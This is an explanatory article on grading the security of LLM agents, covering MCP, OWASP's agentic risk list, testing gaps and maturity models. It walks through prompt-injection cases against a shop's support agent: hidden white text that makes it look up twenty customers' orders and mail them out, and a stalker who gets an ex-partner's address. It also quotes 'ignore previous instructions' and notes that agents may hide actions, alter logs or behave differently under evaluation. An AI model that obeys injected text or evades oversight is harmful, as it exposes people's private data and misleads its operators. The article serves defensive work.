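# Security maturity assessment for LLM agents: what it grades and what ordinary security testing misses

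## How an LLM agent works and where it can be attacked

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as querying a database, running a command or sending an email, and carries them out through tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and browse the web. Because an agent's actions can do damage, its operators need to know how well they have protected it. One way to find out is a security maturity assessment, in which an assessor compares a deployment (one agent in use, with its model, prompts, tools, credentials and data) against an ordered scale and assigns it a level. The level is meaningful only if the scale covers the points where attackers can get in.

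Suppose an online shop has put an agent in charge of its support mailbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders in the customer database, issues refunds of up to £50 and replies to the sender. Many real deployments also read text from strangers, have access to private data, and can send both money and messages.

### The agent loop

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a shell command or sending an email. The developer gives the model a description of each one: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. For the shop's refund tool the arguments would be an order number and an amount. The model receives this description and, later, the result, but never the code in between, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The loop in that guide, applied to the shop, runs like this:

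1. The surrounding program sends the model the shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the text of a new email.
2. The model produces a structured request, for instance a call to the order-lookup tool with the order number from the email.
3. The program runs the lookup against the customer database.
4. The program sends the model a new message that contains everything so far, plus the order record.
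5. The model produces another request, say for a £20 refund, and the cycle continues until it produces a final answer or the program stops it.

In Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code handles the request in step 2 and can block it before the action in step 3. Operators can easily overlook the exception, which is that Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers. These calls usually appear in the operator's program only once they have finished, so an operator who wants to restrict those tools has to do so beforehand.

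Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the loop as a control system. At each step $t$ the agent updates its memory $M_t$ from the previous memory, the new observation $O_t$, the previous reasoning $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from its last action:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

It then draws a plan and an action from probability distributions that the model, with weights $\theta$, defines:

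$$Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$$

An attacker can influence the agent without changing $\theta$. In the shop, the customer's email is an observation and the order record comes back as feedback. Text in either one enters $M_t$, which shapes both the plan and the action. Each memory is used to form the next, so the text can keep influencing the agent long after the agent first read it. The model also samples its output, so the same email may lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on another.

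Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, and the agent's program connects to it as a client. The MCP maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main development kits when they released the current version on 28 July 2026. In that version, the web request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a checkpoint that all traffic passes through) can allow or block a tool without opening the message. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers could block the shop's refund tool but could not distinguish a £20 refund from a £2,000 one.

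The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most security decisions to the people who use it. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that the security of MCP's access controls depends on how carefully each developer implements them. The fact that an agent uses MCP is therefore not evidence that it is protected or unprotected.

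### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent's input, as a customer might in a chat window. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. A malicious email to the shop's agent counts as indirect injection because the agent works for the shop and reads customers' emails as content.

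The weakness arises because the program gives the model the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the email and the order record as one stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's content as a command. A language model offers no equivalent guarantee, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training models to give the operator's instructions priority and by marking outside text as data. David C doubts that anything will remove the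 risk altogether, and advises against using an LLM where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into acting for them. In the shop example, a customer writes about a late parcel and adds a paragraph in white letters on a white background. It tells the support system to verify the complaint by looking up the last twenty orders and including the names and addresses in the reply. The customer has no access to the database, but the agent does. If the model follows these instructions, the program runs twenty lookups and sends the results to the customer. Every call uses a tool that the operator approved, and the attack requires no stolen password or bug in the shop's code.

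This is possible when an agent can reach private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside, a combination practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum describes one proposed remedy, denying the agent at least one of the three. For email agents, it suggests options such as accepting messages only from trusted senders or sending only to approved recipients. Neither would help the shop much, because a support mailbox has to accept mail from strangers and the approved recipient of the reply is the customer who wrote the attack. Restricting the data works better. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders, the hidden paragraph yields nothing the customer did not already know.

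Besides sending emails, an attacker can put instructions in the delivery notes in the shop's order records, which customers write and the agent reads. A tool from an outside supplier is risky both because its code may be malicious and because its output goes straight into the model's context. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds document collections that the agent searches, stored memory and messages from other agents. It advises assuming that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything executes it.

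### Four places for a control

A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects harm. In the shop's loop there are four places to put one.

The operator can intervene earliest by controlling what the model reads. They can filter incoming email for suspected injections, mark it as outside text, or keep some sources away from the model entirely. Filters and markings make an injection less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" fails as soon as an attacker rewords it, and David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases.

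The shop can also limit which actions the agent may take. If it writes "refund no more than £50" into the model's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the model complies. The shop can instead put the limit in a policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. The engine will refuse a £500 refund however persuasive the email was. Both versions look identical in a demonstration with honest customers, so an assessor needs to know where the limit is enforced.

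The program also needs credentials to use the database, the payment provider and the mail server. These are passwords, keys or tokens that give access to whoever presents them. Whose credentials the agent uses determines what a successful attack can reach. A fooled agent can read every customer's records if it has an administrator's database password, but only the current customer's orders if its token is limited to those. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. It also matters whether the model can see the credential, because a key that appears in the model's text can end up in a reply.

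Last, the shop can check what leaves the agent. It can search each reply for other customers' addresses before sending it, and reject a tool call whose arguments do not have the expected form. These checks also catch mistakes that no attacker caused, such as a reply that quotes the wrong person's order.

Controls of the last three kinds can be deterministic, so the same request always gets the same answer. The Frontier Model Forum considers the tools and the environment they run in well suited to such conventional controls, which it notes can determine how far the damage spreads. These controls can also block legitimate requests. For example, an agent that may look up only the sender's own orders cannot help a customer who writes from a partner's address.

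### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The best-known list of risks for agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and technology providers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario that launched the list, briefly describes each category. The last column of the table is an interpretation, because OWASP did not build the list around the four places above.

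| Category | What goes wrong | Where a control helps |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | What it reads; the other three limit the damage |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Actions |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope | Credentials |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent loads, such as an MCP server | Partly: what it reads, actions |
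| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Natural-language input ends in running code | Actions, what leaves |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text changes behaviour long afterwards | What it reads |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Partly: what it reads, credentials |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | Partly: actions, what leaves |
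| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve harm | Partly: what leaves |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or pursues aims of its own | Partly: actions, credentials |

The four controls address half of the list directly. For the rest, they mostly limit the damage, so operators also need to vet suppliers, authenticate messages between agents, and design approval steps that people won't click through without reading. The design of approval steps matters for any deployment that counts human approval as a safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some forms of approval create only an illusion of oversight.

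OWASP also publishes a broader list of risks for all LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time in August 2026, although relatively few incidents had been recorded. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for this latest edition. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk that comes with an agent's tools and permissions, which now ranks third. The low count for prompt injection is weak evidence of safety, because an operator who does not log what the model read will record a wrong refund but never find the injected sentence that caused it. Limits on actions and credentials reduce the harm whether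 or not anyone identifies the cause.

### The ordinary testing methods

Most organisations already test their software for security, mostly with four methods. In static code analysis, a program examines source code without running it and flags dangerous patterns, such as customer input pasted into a database query. In dynamic scanning, a scanner sends hostile or malformed requests to the running application and checks how it responds. Dependency scanning compares the outside packages an application uses with public lists of known vulnerabilities. In a penetration test, people try to break in, with the owner's permission and within an agreed scope and period, and report how far they got.

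An agent needs all four because it is also conventional software. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks, each of which let an attacker run code remotely, and these methods are designed to find bugs of that kind. The white paragraph in the customer's email, however, contains no malformed input and exploits no listed vulnerability, and a penetration tester will try such an attack only if the agreed scope includes the agent's behaviour.

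## What application security tests and penetration tests miss

Some practitioners doubt that widening the scope of a penetration test is enough. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), the first post in a security testing firm's series on AI, makes the broader claim that test suites built for deterministic software, where the same input always gives the same result, fail when testers apply them to AI. The full argument has five premises:

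1. Ordinary tests look for a flaw in code that a tester can trigger again on demand.
2. An injected agent can do harm through working code and permitted calls.
3. The agent's behaviour varies between runs.
4. Its behaviour also changes when someone changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the data, without any code release.
5. The weakness has no patch like the one that separates data from commands in SQL.

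If all five held without exception, the online shop could pass every test it normally pays for without learning whether a stranger's email can control its support agent.

### One email and four ordinary tests

Suppose the shop's agent connects to the customer database with one shared key that gives access to every customer's record, and the lookup tool finds orders by email address. A man who wants to know where his former partner now lives emails support about a late parcel. In the same email, he claims to have a second account, gives her email address for it, and asks the agent to confirm the delivery address on its latest order. The program passes his message to the model, the model requests a lookup of her order, the program runs the lookup with the shared key, and the agent's reply gives him her home address.

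The table shows what each test would probably report if the shop's own code is sound. The entries are inferred from what the methods are designed to find, not from a trial.

| Step | Static code analysis | Dynamic scanning | Penetration test that leaves out the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | Nothing: the email is not source code | Nothing: the program accepts the message without an error | Nothing: customers are allowed to write in |
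| The model requests her order | Nothing: the request exists only once the model runs | Nothing: the request is well formed | Nothing: the model's choices are out of scope |
| The program runs the lookup | A pass for the query; a warning if the code contains the key | Nothing: the database answers normally | A warning that one key opens every record |
| The reply goes to the attacker | Nothing: the code exists to send replies | Nothing: a scanner cannot tell whose address it is | Nothing, unless the tester reads the replies |

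Dependency scanning finds nothing, because the attack needs no vulnerable package. Static analysis correctly passes the lookup tool, since its parameterised query prevents anyone from injecting a database command. The attacker instead gets the agent to run a legitimate query on behalf of the wrong person.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) attributes this blind spot to how agents separate instructions from data. A conventional program separates them with access checks, input validation and fixed control flow, all of which a static analyser can inspect. An agent often relies on a sentence in the prompt that states which text the model should trust. A static analyser can find that sentence but can't determine whether the model will follow it.

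The shop may not notice the attack afterwards either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar case. An attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted agent's identity. The shop's log would likewise show its support agent looking up an order and answering an email.

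The one warning in the table seriously weakens the claim of poor coverage. A key that opens every record violates least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task needs, and a tester can see that without knowing about language models. If the shop responds by limiting the key to the sender's own orders, the attack fails at the lookup, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. Human testers also routinely check whether working functions serve the wrong person, for instance by changing the order number in a web address to see whether someone else's order appears. The premise that ordinary tests look only for broken code is therefore accurate for scanners but overstated for human testers.

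A tester who ignores the agent may still underrate the finding, because the shared key looks like a moderate problem if an attacker would first have to break into the support program that holds it. With an agent in that program, anyone who can send an email can get the agent to use the key. David C advises designers to assume that an injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. By that measure, the report should rank the shared key as its most serious finding.

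### A conventional flaw in an agent's plumbing

Many flaws in agents don't involve the model at all. One of the best documented is CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in mcp-remote, which is a small program that lets applications built for MCP servers on the same machine reach servers elsewhere. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) explains how the attack works:

1. A user adds the address of a remote MCP server to the configuration file of an application such as Claude Desktop.
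2. The server asks mcp-remote to log in and supplies the web address of a login page.
3. To open that page in a browser on Windows, mcp-remote relies on a package that hands the address to PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program.
4. A malicious server supplies an address with a command embedded in it, and PowerShell runs the command.

On Windows, this let the attacker run any command. On macOS and Linux, they could start programs but had limited control over the arguments. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10. It affected anyone who used versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 to connect to an untrusted server, or to any server over an unencrypted connection that someone on the same network could hijack.

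GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as operating-system command injection, a category that is much older than language models and that static analysers are built to detect. Dependency scanners could match it by version number as soon as the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), appeared on 9 July 2025. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed it. Ordinary methods may still not find such a flaw early, because the dangerous address passes from the server through MCP's official development kit into mcp-remote and then into the package that opens the browser. An analyser that reads only mcp-remote's own files would miss part of that path.

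The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an organisation whose agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation connects a third-party scheduling component to the agent without reviewing the component's privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on permission decisions it cached at start-up, the attacker can call account-management functions, then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A conventional tester would recognise each of these weaknesses, but an operator who replaced ordinary tests with hostile prompts would probably find none of them.

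### Results that vary from run to run

If a tester sends the former partner's email to the agent and the agent refuses, the test shows only that it refused that time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that, besides the model's random sampling, a difference in the agent's context or surroundings can change what it does even when prompts look identical. This variation is a poor fit for the usual way of handling security bugs, in which the tester writes down steps to reproduce the fault and the developer closes the report if those steps don't reproduce it.

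*AI security testing*, a guide from another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, proposes running each attack several times and reporting how often it succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. Even a low success rate matters, because an attacker can write to the shop as often as they like. The guide also recommends testing long conversations separately from single messages, because an agent that refuses a request on the first turn may agree to it by the tenth, after the attacker has reframed it a little each time.

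Measuring a failure that happens only some of the time is not foreign to security work. Companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails and count how many people click. Alpay and Alpay offer a comparable measure for agents. In one of their tests, the model's input contains a secret that belongs to another tenant, meaning another customer of the same system, along with a harmless request. The secret includes a unique marker, so a simple text search can tell whether it leaked. Each attacked run has a control run with the same task but without the forbidden material. Let $V_i$ be 1 if the marker appears in the output of run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The attack's measured advantage over $n$ pairs is then

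$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\text{attack}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\text{control}}$$

The shop could create a dummy customer with an invented address and have testers send the attacking email 200 times. If the address appeared in 12 replies, and in none of 200 replies to a harmless question about a parcel, the advantage would be 6%.

A marker in the reply proves a leak, but the model could also give away the street and town in different words, which this measure would miss. Alpay and Alpay ran their experiments on only two very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so their method is more useful to an operator of a large commercial model than their rates.

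The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners caution that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A low failure rate in testing could then understate the rate in real use, and repeating the same test would not correct the error. Because results also vary between runs, a single clean result is nearly worthless as evidence. Agents can still be tested if testers have time for hundreds of runs and make them resemble real use.

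### Changes that no release records

Companies usually tie their tests to their own releases. Scanners run when developers build a new version, and penetration testers may come once a year or before a launch. The shop's agent can change between tests without any change to its code. The provider may update the model, a manager may reword the standing instructions, or an outside MCP server may return a new tool description. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point out that agents and tools can also load new packages while running.

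Ordinary software can also become insecure without a new release, as mcp-remote shows. A dependency scan of an affected application could have come back clean on 8 July 2025 and reported a critical vulnerability two days later, with no change to the code, because the vulnerability record had appeared in between. Companies deal with this by repeating the scan on a schedule, and they can repeat tests of an agent in the same way. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends rerunning tests regularly, at least before each deployment, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live system.

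Some of that work fits into existing development pipelines. Wilson (2025) argues in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* that automated tests at the build stage can evaluate how well developers' guidelines for a generative model withstand prompt injection. If the shop keeps its agent's instructions alongside its code, rewording them would trigger such a test automatically, but a model update from the provider or a new tool description from outside would not. The shop would have to pin the model version where the provider allows it and rerun the tests whenever a supplier changes something.

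A dependency scan costs little to repeat, whereas an attack test may need hundreds of model runs and a person to review the results. Tests therefore miss silent changes because of when companies run them. The methods already exist, and closing this gap takes money and organisation.

### A weakness without a patch

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, and has noticed that many security professionals with web experience assume the two are alike. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database already handles instructions and data differently. Defences against other classic attacks enforce a similar separation. Some ARM processors, for example, tag regions of memory with their purpose. A language model does not distinguish instructions from data, so a defence has no such separation to enforce.

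A retest therefore proves less about prompt injection than about SQL injection. When a tester finds an SQL injection, they can name the fix, the developer can apply it, and the finding can be closed once a static analyser confirms that every query in the code has the right form. If the tester fools the shop's agent instead, they can recommend better training, clearer marking of outside text or a filter. A retest may then show a lower success rate, but that doesn't prove that an attack with new wording will fail. David C therefore warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

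David C also fears that companies will suffer a wave of breaches as they add generative AI to most of their applications, as happened with SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time many websites had built databases into their core without protection. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. That recovery may be harder to repeat with generative AI, since it depended on a fix that developers could make the default.

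The absence of a patch for the model does not mean that the shop can't fix the attack on the former partner. Alpay and Alpay's analysis separates the two. Let $q$ be the probability that a forbidden item, here her address, remains visible to the model after the defence has acted. Let $p_{\text{open}}$ be the probability of a violation when the model can see the item and $p_{\text{closed}}$ the probability when it can't. The overall risk is

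$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

A warning in the prompt can lower $p_{\text{open}}$, but it cannot keep the address out of the model's input, and the shop can learn how well the warning works only by attacking the agent repeatedly. A key limited to the sender's own orders brings $q$ to zero for that address. The model could then leak the address only by guessing it, so $p_{\text{closed}}$ is close to zero. A tester can verify this limit with a few direct database queries, without running the model.

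If the shop also checks each output before it takes effect, and the check misses a violation with probability at most $r$, the risk that a violation gets through falls further:

$$R_{\text{exec}} \leq r\,\bigl(q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,\delta\bigr)$$

Here $\delta$ is an upper limit on $p_{\text{closed}}$. The result covers only the item and the route that the tester considered. If her address is also in an old conversation that the agent keeps in memory, $q$ is no longer zero. A narrower key also doesn't prevent harm that the rules permit, such as an undeserved £40 refund on the attacker's own order. The fifth premise is therefore right about the model, but particular consequences of fooling the model often have a fix that ordinary methods can verify.

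### Tests and guidance written for agents

OWASP has begun to extend established testing to AI. It released version 1.0 of its AI testing guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The guide lists 32 tests: 14 of the application, seven of the model, six of the infrastructure and five of the data. The tests that matter most to the shop cover indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, the limits of agentic behaviour, plugin boundaries and misuse of capabilities. Others cover topics such as bias and hallucination, so a company could complete much of the list without learning whether an email can control its agent. The guide is still an incubator project, OWASP's label for early-stage work. A companion, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), sets out requirements that an assessor can check.

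The OWASP AI Exchange shows how a penetration test can take in an agent without ceasing to be a penetration test. It divides the work into four layers:

- The model's reasoning, where testers try prompt injection and attempt to redirect the agent's goal.
- Tool execution, where they try to bypass validation, tamper with arguments or call tools without permission.
- Infrastructure, where they look for exposed credentials and check whether the agent can suppress or alter its own logs.
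- Messages between agents, where they forge identities and tamper with content.

Only testing the first layer depends entirely on persuading a model. For tool execution, the guide tells testers to send crafted calls straight to the component that controls access. At the shop, a tester would request the former partner's order directly while presenting the attacker's identity. If the record comes back, the control has failed, however reliably the model declines such requests in conversation. The guide applies the same rule to document search: a system fails if it returns text the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model leaves that text out of its answer.

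The guide treats conventional and AI-specific testing as separate disciplines and recommends combining them, partly because an MCP server can have SQL injection flaws like any other server. The testing team needs people who understand machine learning and people who know how to break into systems. It should also list what it did not test, since the guide counts gaps in coverage as findings.

Governments take a similar view. In the joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners ask organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks because, they argue, AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Their prerequisites for deploying agents are mostly familiar measures, such as least privilege, short-lived credentials and OWASP's older verification standard for applications. The US National Security Agency released the guidance on 30 April 2026,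 according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May.

This is consistent with the claim that ordinary testing falls short, because a framework tells an organisation what to protect and who is responsible, and it can stay in place while the tests inside it change. The agencies ask for new penetration tests and red-team exercises (simulated attacks) "specifically targeting agentic behaviours". They also call component-by-component analysis insufficient, because risks often emerge from the way components interact. For example, the shop's mailbox, model, lookup tool and mail server can each work as designed and still disclose a stranger's home address when combined.

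The agencies are also less confident than OWASP's testers that better tests will show whether an agent is secure. They write that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, leaving gaps that make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. For now, they recommend agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. The shop's agent would probably not qualify, because it handles home addresses and refunds.

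### How far the claim holds

Some people extend the claim from tests to certificates. Jannawar writes in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* that SOC 2 and ISO 27001 provide no coverage of prompt injection and other flaws specific to language models. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service provider's controls, and ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security across an organisation, so neither is a test of an agent. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly a company has tested its agent, if at all.

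Static analysis, conventional dynamic scanning and dependency scanning cover injected behaviour poorly by design, because they examine code, error responses and version numbers, and the attack on the former partner changes none of these. They remain the right tools for flaws like the one in mcp-remote. A penetration test also covers injected behaviour poorly if its scope leaves out the agent, the testers try each attack only once, or they lack the skill to attack a model, but a company can change all three in the contract.

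Testers can't show that a model will resist the next attack, however many have failed, and they can't settle the question by inspecting code, although they can for SQL injection. Testing can't prove that ordinary software is free of every flaw either, but developers can often remove a whole class of flaw and confirm that it is gone. With an agent, they can do this only for the parts outside the model, such as the database key, the refund limit and the rules about who may receive a reply.

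This verdict is inferred from how the methods work. A better test of the claim would give conventional testers agents with known weaknesses and count what they missed. NVISO and SecureLayer7, which published Srivastava's article, both sell security testing, so they have a commercial interest in how large the gap appears. Until someone runs such a trial, an assessor can rely on the documents behind each test. A clean penetration test report supports a claim of resistance to prompt injection only if the agreed scope includes the agent's behaviour and the report gives the number of attempts and the model version. Without those details, the report is evidence only about the shop's servers and code.

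## Scales that grade an organisation's security programme

Maturity models are scales that grade a whole organisation's security routines, such as who approves an agent, who issues its keys and who reads its logs. The company depends on these routines to test its next agent and to notice when a manager rewords the current one's instructions. A customer can't judge these routines from even a thorough test report, because it describes only one agent on the day of the test.

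A maturity model has four parts. Practice areas divide up the work, for instance into identity, testing and incident response. Ordered levels describe how well established the work in each area is, from improvised to routine and measured. Indicators are statements that are usually true of a company at one level and false of a company below it. Evidence is whatever an assessor examines to check whether an indicator is true. For the online shop, one practice area might be agent credentials, with the indicator "every agent has its own key, limited to its task". The evidence would be a list of the shop's agents, compared with the database's record of what each key can access.

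The design dates from 1987, when the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published a first sketch. The institute developed it into the Capability Maturity Model, and Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) set out the best-known version in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. Its five levels are initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimizing. At Level 3 every project follows a version of the organisation's standard process, at Level 4 the organisation measures that process in detail, and at Level 5 it uses the measurements to keep improving. OWASP later applied the same idea to secure software development in its Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). SAMM doesn't explicitly mention AI, but OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) reports a consensus that it still applies, since AI projects also need threat modelling, security requirements,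 testing and incident response.

Levels record how consistently an organisation applies and monitors a control, which a checklist leaves out. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for grading AI that controls physical equipment, points out that a formally established control may give little assurance if people apply it inconsistently or nobody monitors it. The shop might have a written rule that every agent gets a narrow key and still have launched its last three agents with the shared one. A checklist would count the rule as present, but a maturity assessor should ask how often the shop follows it.

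### OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), released in August 2025, is based on SAMM. It has eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain contains several practices and divides its criteria into two streams, "Create & Promote" and "Measure & Improve". For security testing at the shop, the first stream would cover whether staff attack the agent before launch, and the second whether they track the results and act on them.

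The three levels run from ad hoc awareness to fully integrated and continuously optimised processes, according to Tripwire, a security company's blog. Level 0 means no appreciable activity. SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that a company reaches a level only if it can answer yes to every question up to that point. If it also meets some of the next level's criteria, it earns a plus, as in "Level 1+". In the talk *AI Inside*, project leader Meucci (2025) describes a finer scale on which an answer is worth 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1.

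These two ways of scoring can give very different impressions. Suppose a practice has three questions at Level 1 and the shop scores 1, 1 and 0. The average of 0.67 suggests decent partial maturity, but under the all-or-nothing rule the shop has not reached Level 1. If it scored the zero because it had never tested the agent against hostile emails, the stricter result is more useful to a customer. A report that gives an average should therefore also show the individual answers.

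AIMA's domains mostly follow the stages of building and running a system, so an assessor has to decide where the controls for an agent belong. In one interpretation, prompt injection fits best under threat assessment, in the design domain, and under security testing, in verification. Limits on tools then go under security architecture, credentials under secure deployment, and output checks under security requirements and the tests of those requirements. The placement matters because a manager could honestly report regular "security testing" while thinking only of a web scanner.

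The grade also depends on how thoroughly the assessor checks. AIMA allows a lightweight assessment, which can consist of interviews and a document review, and a detailed one, in which the assessor verifies the answers. In an example from SecurityCareers.help, a manager in a lightweight assessment says that the company carries out regular risk assessments for its AI models, while in a detailed one the assessor reads project documents or interviews staff to confirm that these take place and meet the company's intended quality.

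Meucci recommends AIMA for judging outside suppliers and ranks three answers a supplier might give when a customer asks how mature it is. The worst is that the supplier uses encrypted web connections and follows its own guidelines. An internal assessment report is slightly better, and a certificate from an AIMA assessment is best. This ranking makes sense only if the certificate comes from a detailed assessment, because a lightweight one may contain little more than the supplier's own account of itself.

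AIMA also covers much more than security. A company can improve its overall result by working on fairness and transparency while its agents remain as vulnerable as before, so anyone interested in prompt injection should read the design, implementation, verification and operations grades separately. According to Tripwire, the assessment may remain theoretical because it is too broad for any single team to be responsible for, and tools for testing AI are still limited and fragmented.

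### The Cloud Security Alliance's model

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, released its AI Security Maturity Model on 19 May 2026. It is narrower than AIMA in subject and more detailed about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has twelve categories in three domains:

- The foundational domain contains governance, organisation management, identity and access management, and security monitoring.
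- The structural domain contains the security of infrastructure, models, applications and data.
- The procedural domain contains risk and provider assessment, AI-supported development and the supply chain, compliance and audit, and incident response.

The five levels are initial, repeatable, defined, capable and efficient. Level 1 has no objectives, because a company at that level has no AI-specific capabilities to measure. From Level 2 upwards, each category has one to three control objectives per level, for a total of 48 to 144. Each objective has a tag for the kind of deployment it applies to: models a company hosts itself, models it reaches through a cloud platform, or models it uses directly from a provider. The shop buys access to a commercial model, so it could skip the objectives that apply only to companies running their own.

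All four kinds of control fit clearly into the categories. Application security covers system prompt hardening, input and output checks, restrictions on tools and MCP, and human approval. Identity and access management covers the agent's own identity, the scope of its authorisation and the life cycle of its credentials. Data security includes "permission-aware retrieval", in which a search returns only what the person asking is allowed to see. Incident response includes playbooks for prompt injection.

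Defences against the attack on the former partner fall into three of these categories. Narrowing the database key is an identity measure, restricting lookups to the sender's orders is a data security measure, and checking output for other customers' addresses is an application security measure. If the shop had a good output filter but a key that opened every record, its application security grade could be respectable and its identity grade poor. An average could hide the more serious identity problem, so the twelve separate grades are more informative.

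In one of the Alliance's examples, a company that performs "manual reconciliation across three sources" is at Level 2 but not yet at Level 3. Its staff might compare purchase records, network logs and the register of approved agents by hand to find agents nobody approved. They do the work and can repeat it, but it depends on their remembering to do it. For each objective, the companion document explains why a company that meets it probably has the wider maturity of that level, and lists the evidence an assessor should look at, such as logs, configurations and training records.

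The Alliance leaves manual reconciliation out of its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of the controls that an AI deployment should have, because nobody would recommend it as a final state. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* reports that version 1.1 of the matrix contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains and that a companion questionnaire has 320 questions. Many objectives in the maturity model list the matching controls by number, so a company that wants to reach Level 4 in model security can look up those controls and put them in place.

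The matrix also connects the maturity model to standards that a company may already follow. In July, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and rated 59% of the comparison "No Gap" and 2% "Full Gap". The standard sets requirements and high-level objectives, and the matrix specifies how to carry them out. For the AI risk frameworks of NIST, the US standards agency, the Alliance rated 45% of the comparison "Full Gap", because those frameworks leave infrastructure security to companion documents.

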